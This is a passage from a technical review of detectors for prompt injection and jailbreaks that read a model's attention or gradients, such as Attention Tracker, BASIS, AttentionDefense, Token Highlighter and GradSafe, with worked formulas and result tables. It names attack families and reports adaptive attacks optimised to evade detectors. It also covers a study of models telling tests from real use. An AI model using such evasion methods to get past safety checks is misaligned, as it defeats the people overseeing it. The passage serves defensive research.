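Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the instruction and 0.20 to the data. The other 0.50 goes to the first token and the template markers, which belong to neither part. The focus score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. With an injection in the data, the head gives 0.10 to the instruction and 0.40 to the data, so the score falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40) = 0.20. A detector that flags scores below 0.40 would flag the second input and pass the first.

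The paper defines the score differently, as Kawasaki and Lee point out. Its formula averages A(I) without dividing by anything, which gives 0.30 for the clean input in the example and 0.10 under injection. This makes the paper's score more sensitive than the code's to changes in an attention sink. If the first token took another quarter of the head's attention on the clean input, leaving 0.15 for the instruction and 0.10 for the data, the code's score would still be 0.60, but the paper's would fall to 0.15, close to its value under injection.

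This difference may not matter much in practice. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later injection detector, tested six ways of combining the two attention totals, including the instruction's share alone and the ratio. All six detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on one model and one task. The detector in *BASIS* learns a weight for each head, though, whereas Attention Tracker takes a plain average.

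Computing the score does not require a second run of the model, because the model already produces the attention weights while processing the prompt, though a service has to use memory to expose them. Hung and colleagues report only AUROC, so anyone deploying the method has to set a detection threshold using labelled examples from their own traffic.

### Original results

Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on two sets of prompt injections, Open-Prompt-Injection and one from deepset. Open-Prompt-Injection has 2,000 inputs, which combine five tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection, with four styles of attack. They compared Attention Tracker with two other methods that need no dedicated detection model. One prompts the model itself to judge whether the text is safe. The other, known-answer detection, prompts the model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text, and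 flags the text if the word doesn't appear in the response. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Model | Open-Prompt-Injection: Attention Tracker | Known answer | Asking the model | deepset: Attention Tracker | Known answer | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Phi-3 3B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
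| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Two text classifiers trained on injections each did well on only one of the two test sets. Protect AI's detector scored 0.69 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.90 on deepset, while Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 and 0.75. Attention Tracker was the only method that did well on both sets with every model, including the smallest, which could hardly tell whether a text was safe when asked directly.

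The deepset result is weaker evidence than it looks. The data contain no instructions, so Hung and colleagues put "Say xxxxxx" before every prompt, an instruction with the same form as the one they had used to choose the heads. When they tried 14 instructions on Qwen2, the AUROC ranged from 0.893, slightly below the 0.90 of Protect AI's classifier, to 0.979 with "Say xxxxxx". This objection doesn't apply to Open-Prompt-Injection, which has real instructions and gave even better scores, but its attacks follow a few fixed templates.

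Longer data could also lower the score without any attack, because more of the attention would then go to the data. Hung and colleagues lengthened the data for Llama 3, and the score fell only slightly. Kawasaki and Lee later found detection near chance for most model families when the data were long outputs from an agent's tools. They also corrected a bug in the public code that misplaced the boundary between instruction and data for some models. The accuracy of a focus score depends on that boundary, since misassigning even a few tokens can count their attention on the wrong side of the ratio.

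### Why the focus score doesn't carry over to jailbreaks

The focus score compares attention to a trusted instruction with attention to outside data, but a jailbreak attempt may contain no outside data. If a detector counts the user's message as the instruction, A(D) is zero and the code's focus score is A(I)/A(I) = 1 for every prompt, harmful or not.

A detector could instead treat the developer's system prompt as the instruction and the user's message as the data. The formula then gives a usable number, but the model is supposed to act on the user's message, so a harmless request may also score low. For example, if the system prompt asks for polite answers in English and a user asks for a film script about a character who protects their creations, the model has to attend closely to the user's request. A model without a system prompt would have no A(I) to measure.

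Splitting the message into the request and the frame around it would better match the structure of an injection. But this requires first finding the harmful request, and a detector that could do that reliably would have little need for the focus score. Even with a correct split, it is not obvious whether attention should shift toward the request or away from it. A successful injection makes the model drop its original task, whereas a jailbroken model still has to draw on the harmful request at some point to answer it.

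### AttentionDefense and a second model

In *AttentionDefense*, Siska and Sankaran (2025) of Microsoft detect jailbreak attempts by running each user message through a small language model with a fixed system prompt, which takes the place of the missing data span. The model generates a single token, and the detector reads the last layer's attention from that token to every token of the system prompt.

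Because the system prompt never changes, every message produces the same number of weights. With 20 system-prompt tokens and 32 heads, there are 640 weights. The software standardises the weights within each head and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The user's message affects the result only by changing the attention on the system prompt.

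Siska and Sankaran tried two types of system instruction. One told the model not to provide harmful content, and the other told it to refuse attempts to override its instructions. They tested three wordings of each, alone and in combination. For the main version of the detector, an instruction about overrides worked best on its own. Combining the longest wording of both types gave the lowest score. They chose between these options using one of the two jailbreak sets they report results on, so the results on that set are probably somewhat optimistic.

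They trained the classifier on 1,400 jailbreak prompts from the TrustLLM benchmark and 4,500 harmless prompts that GPT-4 generated from Wikipedia articles. They tested it on 269 known jailbreaks that other researchers had collected from the internet and 577 new variants that a group of cooperating language models wrote from the known ones. The harmless test prompts were 2,000 questions from the public Natural Questions collection.

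Siska and Sankaran set each detector's threshold so that more than 99% of its alarms were correct, and reported the F1 score. The last column below gives the approximate share of new jailbreaks caught, calculated from F1 by assuming that exactly 99% of alarms are correct.

| Detector | F1, known jailbreaks | F1, new jailbreaks | New jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.20 | 0.41 | 26% |
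| Sentence Transformer embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 | 59% |
| OpenAI ada-2 embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 | 51% |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 76% |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 | 45% |
| GPT-4 before safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 | 76% |
| GPT-4 after safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 | 95% |

AttentionDefense with Phi-2 was about as good on known jailbreaks as a classifier that used OpenAI's text embeddings. It was clearly better on the new variants, because only the embedding classifier got worse, but AttentionDefense still missed about a quarter of them. Asking the safety-trained GPT-4 for a verdict worked much better, though GPT-4 is far larger and costs more to run.

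At this threshold, the detector would have flagged about four of the 2,000 harmless questions in the test with new jailbreaks. That is a low false positive rate, but the questions were easy. Siska and Sankaran's example of a harmless prompt is a one-line question about an actress's age. Their example of a jailbreak is a chatty paragraph that praises a programmer's web-scraping skills and asks for tips. Many chat services would answer that paragraph, so its label is doubtful. The two examples also differ in length and style, so a classifier could learn those differences instead of anything about safety. Standardising the weights may remove some of the effect of length. A baseline that used only message length would show how much of the score depends on it.

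System-prompt attention explains at best how Phi-2 responds to jailbreaks, though Siska and Sankaran present it as an explanation of how language models respond. The model that the service is protecting has its own weights and training, attention heads that don't correspond to Phi-2's, and usually a different system prompt, so the two models could respond to the same prompt in opposite ways. A coloured map from Phi-2 can't show whether the protected model recognised the request as harmful, or which words led it to answer.

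The choice of Phi-2 widens this gap. Phi-2 has no safety training, and Siska and Sankaran found that only 8% of its replies to the new jailbreaks were refusals or similarly cautious. Phi-3.5-mini, which does have safety training, gave such replies 41% of the time, but its attention to the system prompt was a much weaker signal. The better detector was therefore the model with hardly any refusal behaviour for a jailbreak to defeat. That detector may be responding to text about instructions and rules, which is common in jailbreaks, and may not show how a refusal fails.

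A detector that measures attention in a second model needs only the text of the message, so it can protect a closed model. In that role it is a text filter with unusual features, and its false positives and false negatives matter more than its attention maps. Anyone who changes the detector's system prompt has to regenerate the attention data and retrain the classifier.

### Two designs from 2026

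Two newer detectors use signals from the target model itself. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* tests its detector on jailbreak attempts, while BASIS is tested on prompt injection, so their scores can't be compared directly.

| | *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Jailbreak attempts, mostly personas, role-play and orders to drop safety rules | Prompt injection with fixed templates |
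| Input | Attention outputs and activations, separately for each layer | Share of attention on the instruction, for every head |
| Size of the input after reduction | 20 numbers per prompt and layer | One number per head |
| Training labels | Jailbreak or harmless | Injection present or absent; injection followed or resisted |
| Models | Eight, of which four had no instruction training | Six chat models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters |
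| Detection result | High F1 in every model, given as curves by layer | AUROC of 1.000 in every model |

#### Tensor decomposition

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* uses the attention output AV instead of the attention weights A. The output includes the value vectors, so it captures what a head passes on as well as where the head attends. But it is much harder to interpret than the weights, because its numbers don't correspond to shares of attention on particular words.

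For one layer, the software stacks the outputs for all training prompts into a three-dimensional table, a tensor, with one axis for prompts, one for positions in the text and one for the numbers in each vector. A prompt of 500 tokens in a model with vectors of length 4,096 contributes about two million entries. CP decomposition, a standard technique, approximates every entry as a sum of products:

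*x*ᵢⱼₖ ≈ Σᵣ *a*ᵢᵣ *b*ⱼᵣ *c*ₖᵣ

Here *i* stands for the prompt, *j* for the position and *k* for the place in the vector. Suppose the sum has two terms. If the prompt has the values 2 and 1, the position 0.5 and 1, and the place in the vector 3 and 0.2, the entry is 2 × 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 3.2. All prompts share the same *b* and *c* values, so only the *a* values differ between prompts. The paper uses 20 terms, which gives each prompt 20 *a* values, and trains a simple classifier on them. It repeats this for each layer, once with the attention outputs and once with the activations.

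The classifiers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in all eight models, starting from the early layers. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* takes this to mean that models encode adversarial intent soon after they start processing a prompt. A simpler explanation may be that the classifiers mostly recognise the style of jailbreak prompts, which a text filter could also do. They worked even on four models that had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests, and so had no refusal to bypass. One of these four, Mamba, moves information between tokens without attention. The data include no GCG-type machine-optimised strings or PAIR attacks, so there is little variety in style to test this explanation against.

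The classifiers also control the layer-skipping defence mentioned in the first section. When a layer's estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeded 0.7, the defence skipped either that layer's output or only its attention component. The test model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. Skipping whole layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts, counting broken output as a success, and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts with a normal answer. Skipping only the attention component stopped 61 and left 92. Attention therefore seems to carry part of what these prompts need to work, but the rest of the layer matters too. Neither result was compared with the same model without skipping, so some of the 78 prompts might have failed anyway.

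Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role-play, and they repeated their demands throughout the prompt. The paper also suggests that an attack can evade detection by raising the estimate a little in many layers without passing the threshold in any.

#### BASIS

BASIS uses the same ratio as the focus score in Attention Tracker's code, but keeps it for every head instead of averaging it over a few heads. It then trains two logistic regression probes, which multiply each head's ratio by a learned weight and convert the sum into a probability. A penalty during training pushes most of the weights to exactly zero.

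Qin and colleagues train the existence probe on clean and attacked inputs to estimate the probability that the data contain an injection. They train the breach probe only on attacked inputs, to estimate the probability that the model will follow the injection. They label each attack by letting the model answer it once and checking whether the reply matches the text the attacker wanted. BASIS rejects an input only if both probabilities are above their thresholds. With thresholds of 0.5, an input scoring 0.98 for existence and 0.10 for breach would pass, because the low breach score indicates that the model will probably ignore the injection and finish its task.

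The existence probe for Qwen3-8B needs only about 10 heads for each task, and nearly all of them attend less to the instruction when an injection appears, as in Attention Tracker. The breach probe usually needs 100 to 300 heads, and some of these attend more to the instruction when the attack succeeds. In Mistral-Nemo, another of the six models, the existence probe's heads were mostly in early layers and the breach probe's in middle and deep layers. The presence of an injection and its success therefore produce different attention patterns. The existence score predicted attack success poorly, with an AUROC of 0.707, while the breach probe averaged 0.953 over all models and tasks.

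On detection alone, BASIS gained almost nothing over the older Attention Tracker, as both had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. These scores probably reflect the test more than the detectors, because every attack template puts the injection after the data and every injection ends with the same instruction to output nothing else. An existence probe trained on one style of attack also detected the other five perfectly, but since all six share that ending and position, this is weak evidence that it would recognise an injection written differently. In Gupta and Tembey's experiment, described in the first section, Attention Tracker did much worse on failed injections.

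The two detectors differ in how they handle injections that the model resists. Qin and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification with six instruction templates. The first is a plain task description, and each later one adds a safeguard, such as tags around the data or a reminder of the task at the end. They ran 500 attacks against each template.

| Template | Attacks the model resisted | Resisted attacks that Attention Tracker rejected | Resisted attacks that BASIS rejected | Successful attacks that BASIS missed |
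|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 322 | 100% | 12.4% | 8 of 178 |
| 1 | 235 | 100% | 8.9% | 19 of 265 |
| 2 | 457 | 100% | 9.2% | 9 of 43 |
| 3 | 450 | 100% | 6.2% | 6 of 50 |
| 4 | 500 | 100% | 0.2% | none succeeded |
| 5 (all safeguards) | 500 | 100% | 0.0% | none succeeded |

With the plain template, Attention Tracker would have blocked 322 inputs that the model would have handled correctly. BASIS blocked about 40 of them and missed 8 of the 178 successful attacks. No attack succeeded with templates 4 and 5, so a defence that rejected nothing would have done just as well. With template 2, BASIS missed about a fifth of the successful attacks.

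Other tasks were harder. On translation with Qwen3-32B and all safeguards in place, the model resisted 310 of 500 attacks. BASIS rejected 38.4% of those 310 and missed 50 of the 190 that succeeded. A translation model has to translate everything in the text, including injected instructions, which may make it harder to tell from attention whether it is translating an instruction or obeying it.

Whether to let resisted injections through depends on the service. An email assistant that stops working whenever someone sends it a crude injection is easy to sabotage, so the breach probe helps there. A security team that wants to know who is attacking would still need the existence probe's alarms. If one missed breach could do serious damage, the team may prefer to reject everything suspicious and accept the lost work.

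Qin and colleagues also used the breach probe to compare instruction templates before deployment, averaging its estimates over many attacks to predict how well each template would resist attack. Across 144 combinations of model, task and template, the predicted ranking almost exactly matched the ranking by actual attack success rate. Tags and separate roles gave unreliable protection. Repeating the task after the data and adding an explicit safety rule helped much more, usually cutting the success rate by 30 to 70 percentage points compared with the plain template.

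Qin and colleagues then let an attacker see the probe scores. They used GCG to search for text that would make the injection succeed while keeping the breach score low. On sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B, 45 of 50 such attacks succeeded when nothing blocked them, and BASIS missed 12 of the 45. When the search targeted the existence probe instead, BASIS blocked every successful attack. In this small test on one task, the breach probe was therefore easier to fool than the existence probe.

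A breach probe would be valuable against jailbreaks too, since it could warn a service just before the model complies. In the closest test so far, by Sorokoletova and colleagues, attention features only weakly predicted which harmful poems would get an unsafe answer. Their features and model differ from those of BASIS. Labels are also harder to get for jailbreaks, because someone has to judge whether each reply is harmful before training can begin, whereas BASIS gets its labels by matching a fixed string.

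## Integrated gradients and other gradient methods

Feature attribution, unlike an attention map, starts from one number that the analyst wants to explain. Gradient methods score each token of the prompt using the gradient of that number with respect to the token's embedding. Computing the gradients requires a backward pass through the layers, from output to input, which adds to the computation needed to read the prompt.

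### Choosing the number to explain

The analyst has to choose a proxy for refusal because no single number inside a language model represents it. The same prompt can get different attributions depending on the proxy.

The refusal score takes the least compute of the options and is available as soon as the model has read the prompt. But it ignores every possible first word except the ones it compares. Suppose the logits are 6 for "I", 2 for "Sorry" and 1 for "Sure", and all other words are negligible. The refusal score is 2 − 1 = 1, which suggests a refusal. But "Sorry" and "Sure" together have only 2.4% of the probability. "I" has the other 97.6%, and a reply that opens with "I" may continue with "can't help" or with "can explain".

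A full opening phrase is less ambiguous. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) uses the probability that the model begins with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." Hardly any refusal starts that way, but the probability depends on the exact wording. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and the rest of the phrase only 0.05 after it, because it is likely to write "Sure, here is a script" instead, the full phrase gets 0.045. A reply in a cipher or a data format may comply without any such opening. Harmless prompts also make agreement likely, so the probability measures the model's willingness to answer rather than the harmfulness of the prompt.

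The probability of a whole answer covers what the model actually writes, but using it requires the analyst either to wait for the answer, which is too late for an early warning, or to supply one. Many words in an answer also simply reflect its topic, so in an answer about film scripts, the word "film" in the prompt would get a high score whether or not the model had been close to refusing.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, looked for a number that avoids both the cost of the whole answer and the ambiguity of the first word. They studied altered images that carry a prompt injection or a jailbreak into models that read both text and images. If the attacked reply and the normal reply open with the same token, such as "I", they show that the gradient of that token's probability is nearly the same for the altered image and the original. The attribution then reflects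 ordinary word prediction and hides the attack. Their substitute is the length of *h*₁, the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the first word. The score for image token *j*, with embedding *e*ⱼ, is

*s*ⱼ = ‖∇ₑⱼ ‖*h*₁‖‖

where ∇ₑⱼ is the gradient with respect to *e*ⱼ and the bars denote a vector's length. Zhang and colleagues prove that this ranks the tokens almost as the gradient of the whole attack answer would. Setting the top-scoring tokens to zero brought attack success close to zero in their tests.

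The proof assumes that the attack succeeds, that the first tokens match and that the model behaves almost linearly around the input. Its error term also depends on the attack being a small change to a clean image. The proof therefore doesn't cover a jailbreak framed as a film script, because the frame makes up most of the prompt. The score also can't show whether the influential tokens it locates push the reply toward refusal or agreement, because the length of an activation vector doesn't indicate either one.

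### How integrated gradients works

Gradient times input is a simple attribution method that multiplies each input by the function's gradient with respect to that input. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has the value 6 at the point (2, 3). Its gradient there is x₂ = 3 with respect to x₁ and x₁ = 2 with respect to x₂, so the method gives the first input a score of 2 × 3 = 6 and the second a score of 3 × 2 = 6. The scores sum to 12, but they should sum to the function's value of 6.

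Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this double counting by using gradients from a whole path of inputs. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x. At a fraction α of the way, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

df/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 turns the left side into f(x) − f(x′). The right side becomes a sum with one term for each input, and that term is the input's score:

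IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores therefore sum to exactly the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

In the example, the path from the baseline (0, 0) passes through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is 3α along the path, which averages 1.5, so the first input's attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so the second input's attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The attributions add up to 6, which equals the difference between the function's values at the input and the baseline.

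A computer can't evaluate the integral for a language model exactly, so it averages the gradients at a limited number of points, often around 50:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/50) Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/50)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to 50

In the example this gives 3.06 for each input, or 6.12 in total. The gap of 0.12 comes from using 50 points instead of a continuous path. Because of completeness, an analyst can measure this error for any prompt by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′). If the gap is large, the analyst can use more steps, each of which needs its own backward pass.

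In a language model, the inputs are the token embeddings, each made up of several thousand numbers. Each number gets its own score, and adding these up gives one score per token. The token scores still satisfy completeness, and they can be positive or negative. When f is the refusal score, a token with a positive score pushes the model towards refusing and one with a negative score pushes it towards answering, relative to the baseline.

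### Saturation

An ordinary gradient can miss an important input if the output has already reached its maximum. Suppose a prompt contains two phrases, and either one alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1. We can model this as f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where each variable is 1 if its phrase is present and 0 if it is absent. When both phrases are present, a slight change to either variable leaves f at 1, so both gradients are zero and neither phrase gets any credit.

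Integrated gradients also includes the part of the path where the output rises. From (0, 0), f rises until α = 0.5 and then stays flat. The gradient for each phrase is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each phrase gets an attribution of 0.5.

Softmax probabilities saturate in the same way. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Llama 2 often gives its first word a probability close to 1, so the gradient of that probability would be tiny for most of the prompt. Logits have no such ceiling, which is one reason to use a difference between logits as the target.

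### Choosing a baseline for text

A black picture is a natural baseline for an image, but text has no obvious counterpart. Analysts use all-zero embeddings, a padding or mask token repeated to the length of the prompt, or harmless filler text. The scores depend on this choice. For the function x₁x₂ at (2, 3), a baseline of (0, 0) gives both inputs a score of 3, while a baseline of (1, 1) gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 3. The scores from the second baseline sum to 5 because the function equals 6 at the input and 1 at that baseline.

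The choice of baseline can even determine whether the attributions explain a higher refusal score or a lower one. Suppose a real prompt has a refusal score of 2. If the baseline is zero embeddings with a score of 0.5, the attributions sum to 1.5 and explain why the model leans more towards refusing the prompt than the baseline. If the baseline is a row of mask tokens with a score of 4, the attributions sum to −2 and explain why the model leans less towards refusing. Both sets of attributions are correct, but a reviewer who doesn't know the baseline could easily misread them.

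The path also passes through points that usually don't match any word's embedding, such as the one halfway between a zero vector and the embedding of "script". The model never trained on sequences of such points, so its gradients there may provide little information about how it processes real text. Integrated gradients still weights them as heavily as the gradients near the actual prompt.

For a jailbreak attempt, the baseline could keep the request, the system prompt and the template markers, and replace only the film-script frame with filler of the same length. The scores would then measure only what the frame's words contribute. The request's words would score zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them, but this wouldn't mean that the request doesn't matter. The remaining scores would still need separate tests of faithfulness.

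### An example on chat prompts

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) used integrated gradients to study which parts of a chat prompt lead a model to classify it as a test instead of real use. They did not study jailbreaks.

They generated 300 prompts and placed each inside fixed instructions to answer with one word, either "Evaluation" or "Deployment". The attribution target was the difference between the logits of those two words at the last position. Starting from a baseline of zero embeddings, they took 50 steps along the path, multiplied the average gradient by the input embedding and summed over dimensions. They excluded scores for the fixed instructions, keeping only those for the prompt's own tokens. They then combined each token's scores across all prompts, leaving out tokens that appeared fewer than three times.

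In Phi-3 Mini, the 5% of tokens with the highest attributions carried about 70% of the signal, and these were mostly formatting cues such as multiple-choice answer markers. In the larger Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% carried about 45%. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model relies on surface patterns, while the larger one uses more of the context.

They also built a dictionary from the scores and gave it to another language model, which rewrote test prompts to look like real use. Of 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests, the rewriting changed the answer for 59.5% in Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% in Phi-3 Medium. This is only weak evidence that the attributions were right, because the rewriting model also had general instructions to remove test-like phrases and invent realistic names, and the study doesn't compare the results with rewriting without the dictionary.

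Dropping the scores of the fixed instructions also breaks completeness, because the remaining scores no longer add up to the full difference in output. Keeping the instructions unchanged in the baseline would avoid this, because their scores would then be zero.

For jailbreaks, an analyst could replace the two labels with a refusing word and a complying word, but the difference between their logits would summarize the model's decision less well. Singh and Chaudhary's instructions force the model to choose between two answers, while a model replying to a jailbreak prompt can start with any word. Adding an instruction to answer only "refuse" or "comply" would restore the two-way choice, but it would change the prompt, and the model's stated choice might differ from what it would have done without the instruction.

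### Token Highlighter

Token Highlighter applies gradients to jailbreak attempts directly, although it uses ordinary gradients and has no baseline. Hu and colleagues designed it as a defence that weakens the most influential parts of a prompt before the model answers. It has four steps:

1. Compute the affirmation loss, −log P(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the prompt's embeddings and *y* is the agreeing sentence quoted above. The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with that sentence.
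2. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to each token's embedding. The length of that gradient is the token's influence.
3. Select the top quarter of the user's tokens by influence. In a prompt of 40 tokens, this means 10 tokens.
4. Multiply the embeddings of those tokens by a factor β, which is 0.3 for Vicuna-7B and 0.5 for Llama 2 7B, and let the model answer the altered prompt. With β = 0.5, an embedding of (0.4, −0.2) becomes (0.2, −0.1).

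Shrinking a token's embedding weakens the token without deleting it. Hu and colleagues chose this "soft removal" because earlier work had found that deleting tokens damages answers to harmless questions.

Token Highlighter scores tokens by the length of their gradients, which has no sign, so it may weaken a word that was helping the model to refuse. For example, a token with embedding (1, 0) has a gradient length of 0.5 whether its gradient is (0.3, −0.4) or (−0.3, 0.4). The dot product of gradient and embedding distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.3 for the first and −0.3 for the second.

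Hu and colleagues tested the defence on six jailbreak methods, including GCG, PAIR, a role-play template, and "many-shot" prompts that begin with invented dialogues in which an assistant agrees to harmful requests. They applied each method to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2 with fairly weak safety training, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 73.0% to 14.2%. The best competing method that preserved the quality of ordinary answers cut it to 24.3%. Llama 2 7B was harder to jailbreak, and all the defences brought its rate close to zero, so the results on that model don't show which defence works best.

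In a control experiment, shrinking randomly chosen tokens stopped fewer attacks. This supports the attributions better than a plausible map would, because it shows that the selected tokens matter more to these attacks than random ones do. It doesn't show why they matter, since weakening a harmful noun can stop an attack by keeping the model from understanding the request, even if the noun played no part in the failure to refuse. Shrinking random tokens also barely affected ordinary answers, so answer quality may depend more on how much the defence shrinks tokens than on which ones it picks.

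The importance of β is clearest when Hu and colleagues combine Token Highlighter with Self-Reminder, the defence that adds a reminder to behave responsibly. The win rate is the share of ordinary questions on which a judge model preferred Vicuna's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

| Defence on Vicuna-7B | β | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder alone | none | 42.7% | 68.4% |
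| With Token Highlighter | 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| With Token Highlighter | 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| With Token Highlighter | 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
| With Token Highlighter | 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

Lowering the value from 0.4 to 0.3 stops most of the remaining attacks with a moderate loss of quality, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 mainly damages ordinary answers. The right value also depends on what is being compared. *Attention Slipping* (2025) compared its own defence with Token Highlighter on four models. It tried three values for Token Highlighter and chose 0.5 for all four models because that value brought the attack success rate closest to that of its own method.

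Hu and colleagues also adapted GCG and another automated attack, TAP, to account for the defence. GCG's success rate rose by about 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on Llama 2, and TAP's rose by 4 and 1.

There is less evidence for Token Highlighter as an explanation. In the GCG prompts that Hu and colleagues print, all the highlighted tokens belong to the optimised string. In the TAP prompts, the highlights include role-play, storytelling and a demand that the reply begin with an agreeing phrase. The method is almost bound to highlight that demand, because its loss measures the probability of such an opening. Three examples are also too few to show how often the highlights are right.

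Token Highlighter doesn't detect jailbreak attempts either. It has no threshold, and it highlights and alters a quarter of every prompt, harmless or not. In harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, the highlights mostly fall on words and marks such as "How", "Please" and "?". Hu and colleagues therefore suggest using it to explain a refusal after it happens.

### Gradient Cuff and GradSafe

Two other methods use gradients to decide whether a prompt is an attack but don't score its words.

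Gradient Cuff measures how easily small changes to a prompt make the model refuse it. Pin-Yu Chen, one of its authors, illustrates this with 100 ordinary prompts and 100 GCG prompts on Vicuna-7B. The model still answered nearly all the ordinary prompts when random noise shifted their embeddings. The GCG prompts worked best without noise, and refusals increased quickly as the noise grew. An optimised string seems to depend on precise embedding values that small shifts disrupt.

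The detector first lets the model answer the prompt several times and calculates the share of replies that aren't refusals. If this share is below 0.5, it flags the prompt. Otherwise, it estimates the gradient of the share with respect to the prompt's embeddings and flags the prompt if the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold. The threshold is calibrated on harmless prompts to keep the false positive rate at a set level, such as 5%.

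If the detector recognises refusals by stock phrases, the share of replies that comply has no computable gradient, because a phrase is either present or absent. Gradient Cuff therefore estimates the slope by trial. Suppose 9 of 10 replies comply with the original prompt and 6 of 10 comply after a random shift of length 0.1. The share has dropped by 0.3, so the slope in that direction is −3. Gradient Cuff averages over several directions to get its estimate.

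The result is a single number for the whole prompt. In Chen's illustration, the noise adds the same vector to every token's embedding, so it can't separate one word's effect from another's. The first step also flags plain harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway. A high detection rate on those requests would be weak evidence of how well the step detects jailbreaks that succeed.

GradSafe, a detector from 2024, pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and computes gradients, which show how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. For harmful prompts, the gradients for certain weights tend to point in similar directions. GradSafe compares a new prompt's gradients on those weights with reference gradients from known harmful prompts and flags the prompt if they match closely. Because the gradients are computed for the model's weights rather than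 the prompt's tokens, a reviewer can't use them to highlight parts of the prompt.

### GradSafe in the FJD comparison

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) broadly tests GradSafe against the paper's own detector, FJD, which uses no gradients. FJD puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt and flags the prompt if the model's most likely first word has a low probability. It also divides the logits by a constant, because otherwise that probability can be too close to 1 to be informative.

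The jailbreak prompts came from AdvBench requests, and the harmless prompts came from three public datasets of conversations and reasoning tasks. The table gives GradSafe's AUROC. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and Cipher combines an encoded request with worked examples. The last row shows one of three handwritten jailbreaks that combine several techniques.

| Jailbreak method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
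|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GCG | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AutoDAN | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Cipher | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Handwritten combination | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

GradSafe performs best on PAIR with Llama 2 7B. It does hardly better than guessing on the handwritten combination with Llama 2 13B, yet that same combination is the attack it detects best on Vicuna 13B. No jailbreak method is reliably easy or hard for it to detect, so a service would need to retest GradSafe for each model and each kind of attack.

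On Llama 2 7B, GradSafe caught 96% of PAIR prompts with a false positive rate of 7%, but only 63% of Cipher prompts with a false positive rate of 21%. The harmless prompts came from the same datasets in both cases, so the thresholds probably differed. A live service could not set a separate threshold for each type of attack.

FJD scored higher than GradSafe in 19 of the 20 combinations in the table. The exception was GCG with Vicuna 7B, where GradSafe scored 0.76 and FJD scored 0.73. The comparison favours FJD somewhat, because Chen and colleagues tuned its constant on training data and ran the competing methods themselves. When they optimised prompts against FJD with full access to Vicuna 7B, its AUROC fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

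A text-only method in the same test raises doubts about what the scores measure. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and filters normally flag high values. On Cipher prompts with Llama 2 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.007, ranking almost every pair the wrong way round. A filter that flagged unusually low perplexity would have scored 0.993, compared with 0.79 for GradSafe. The Cipher prompts share a fixed format, so a detector can recognise them without any knowledge of how the model responds. Flagging low perplexity would fail on GCG's gibberish, where flagging high perplexity scored 0.97, but the Cipher result shows how much of a detection score can come from the format of the test prompts.

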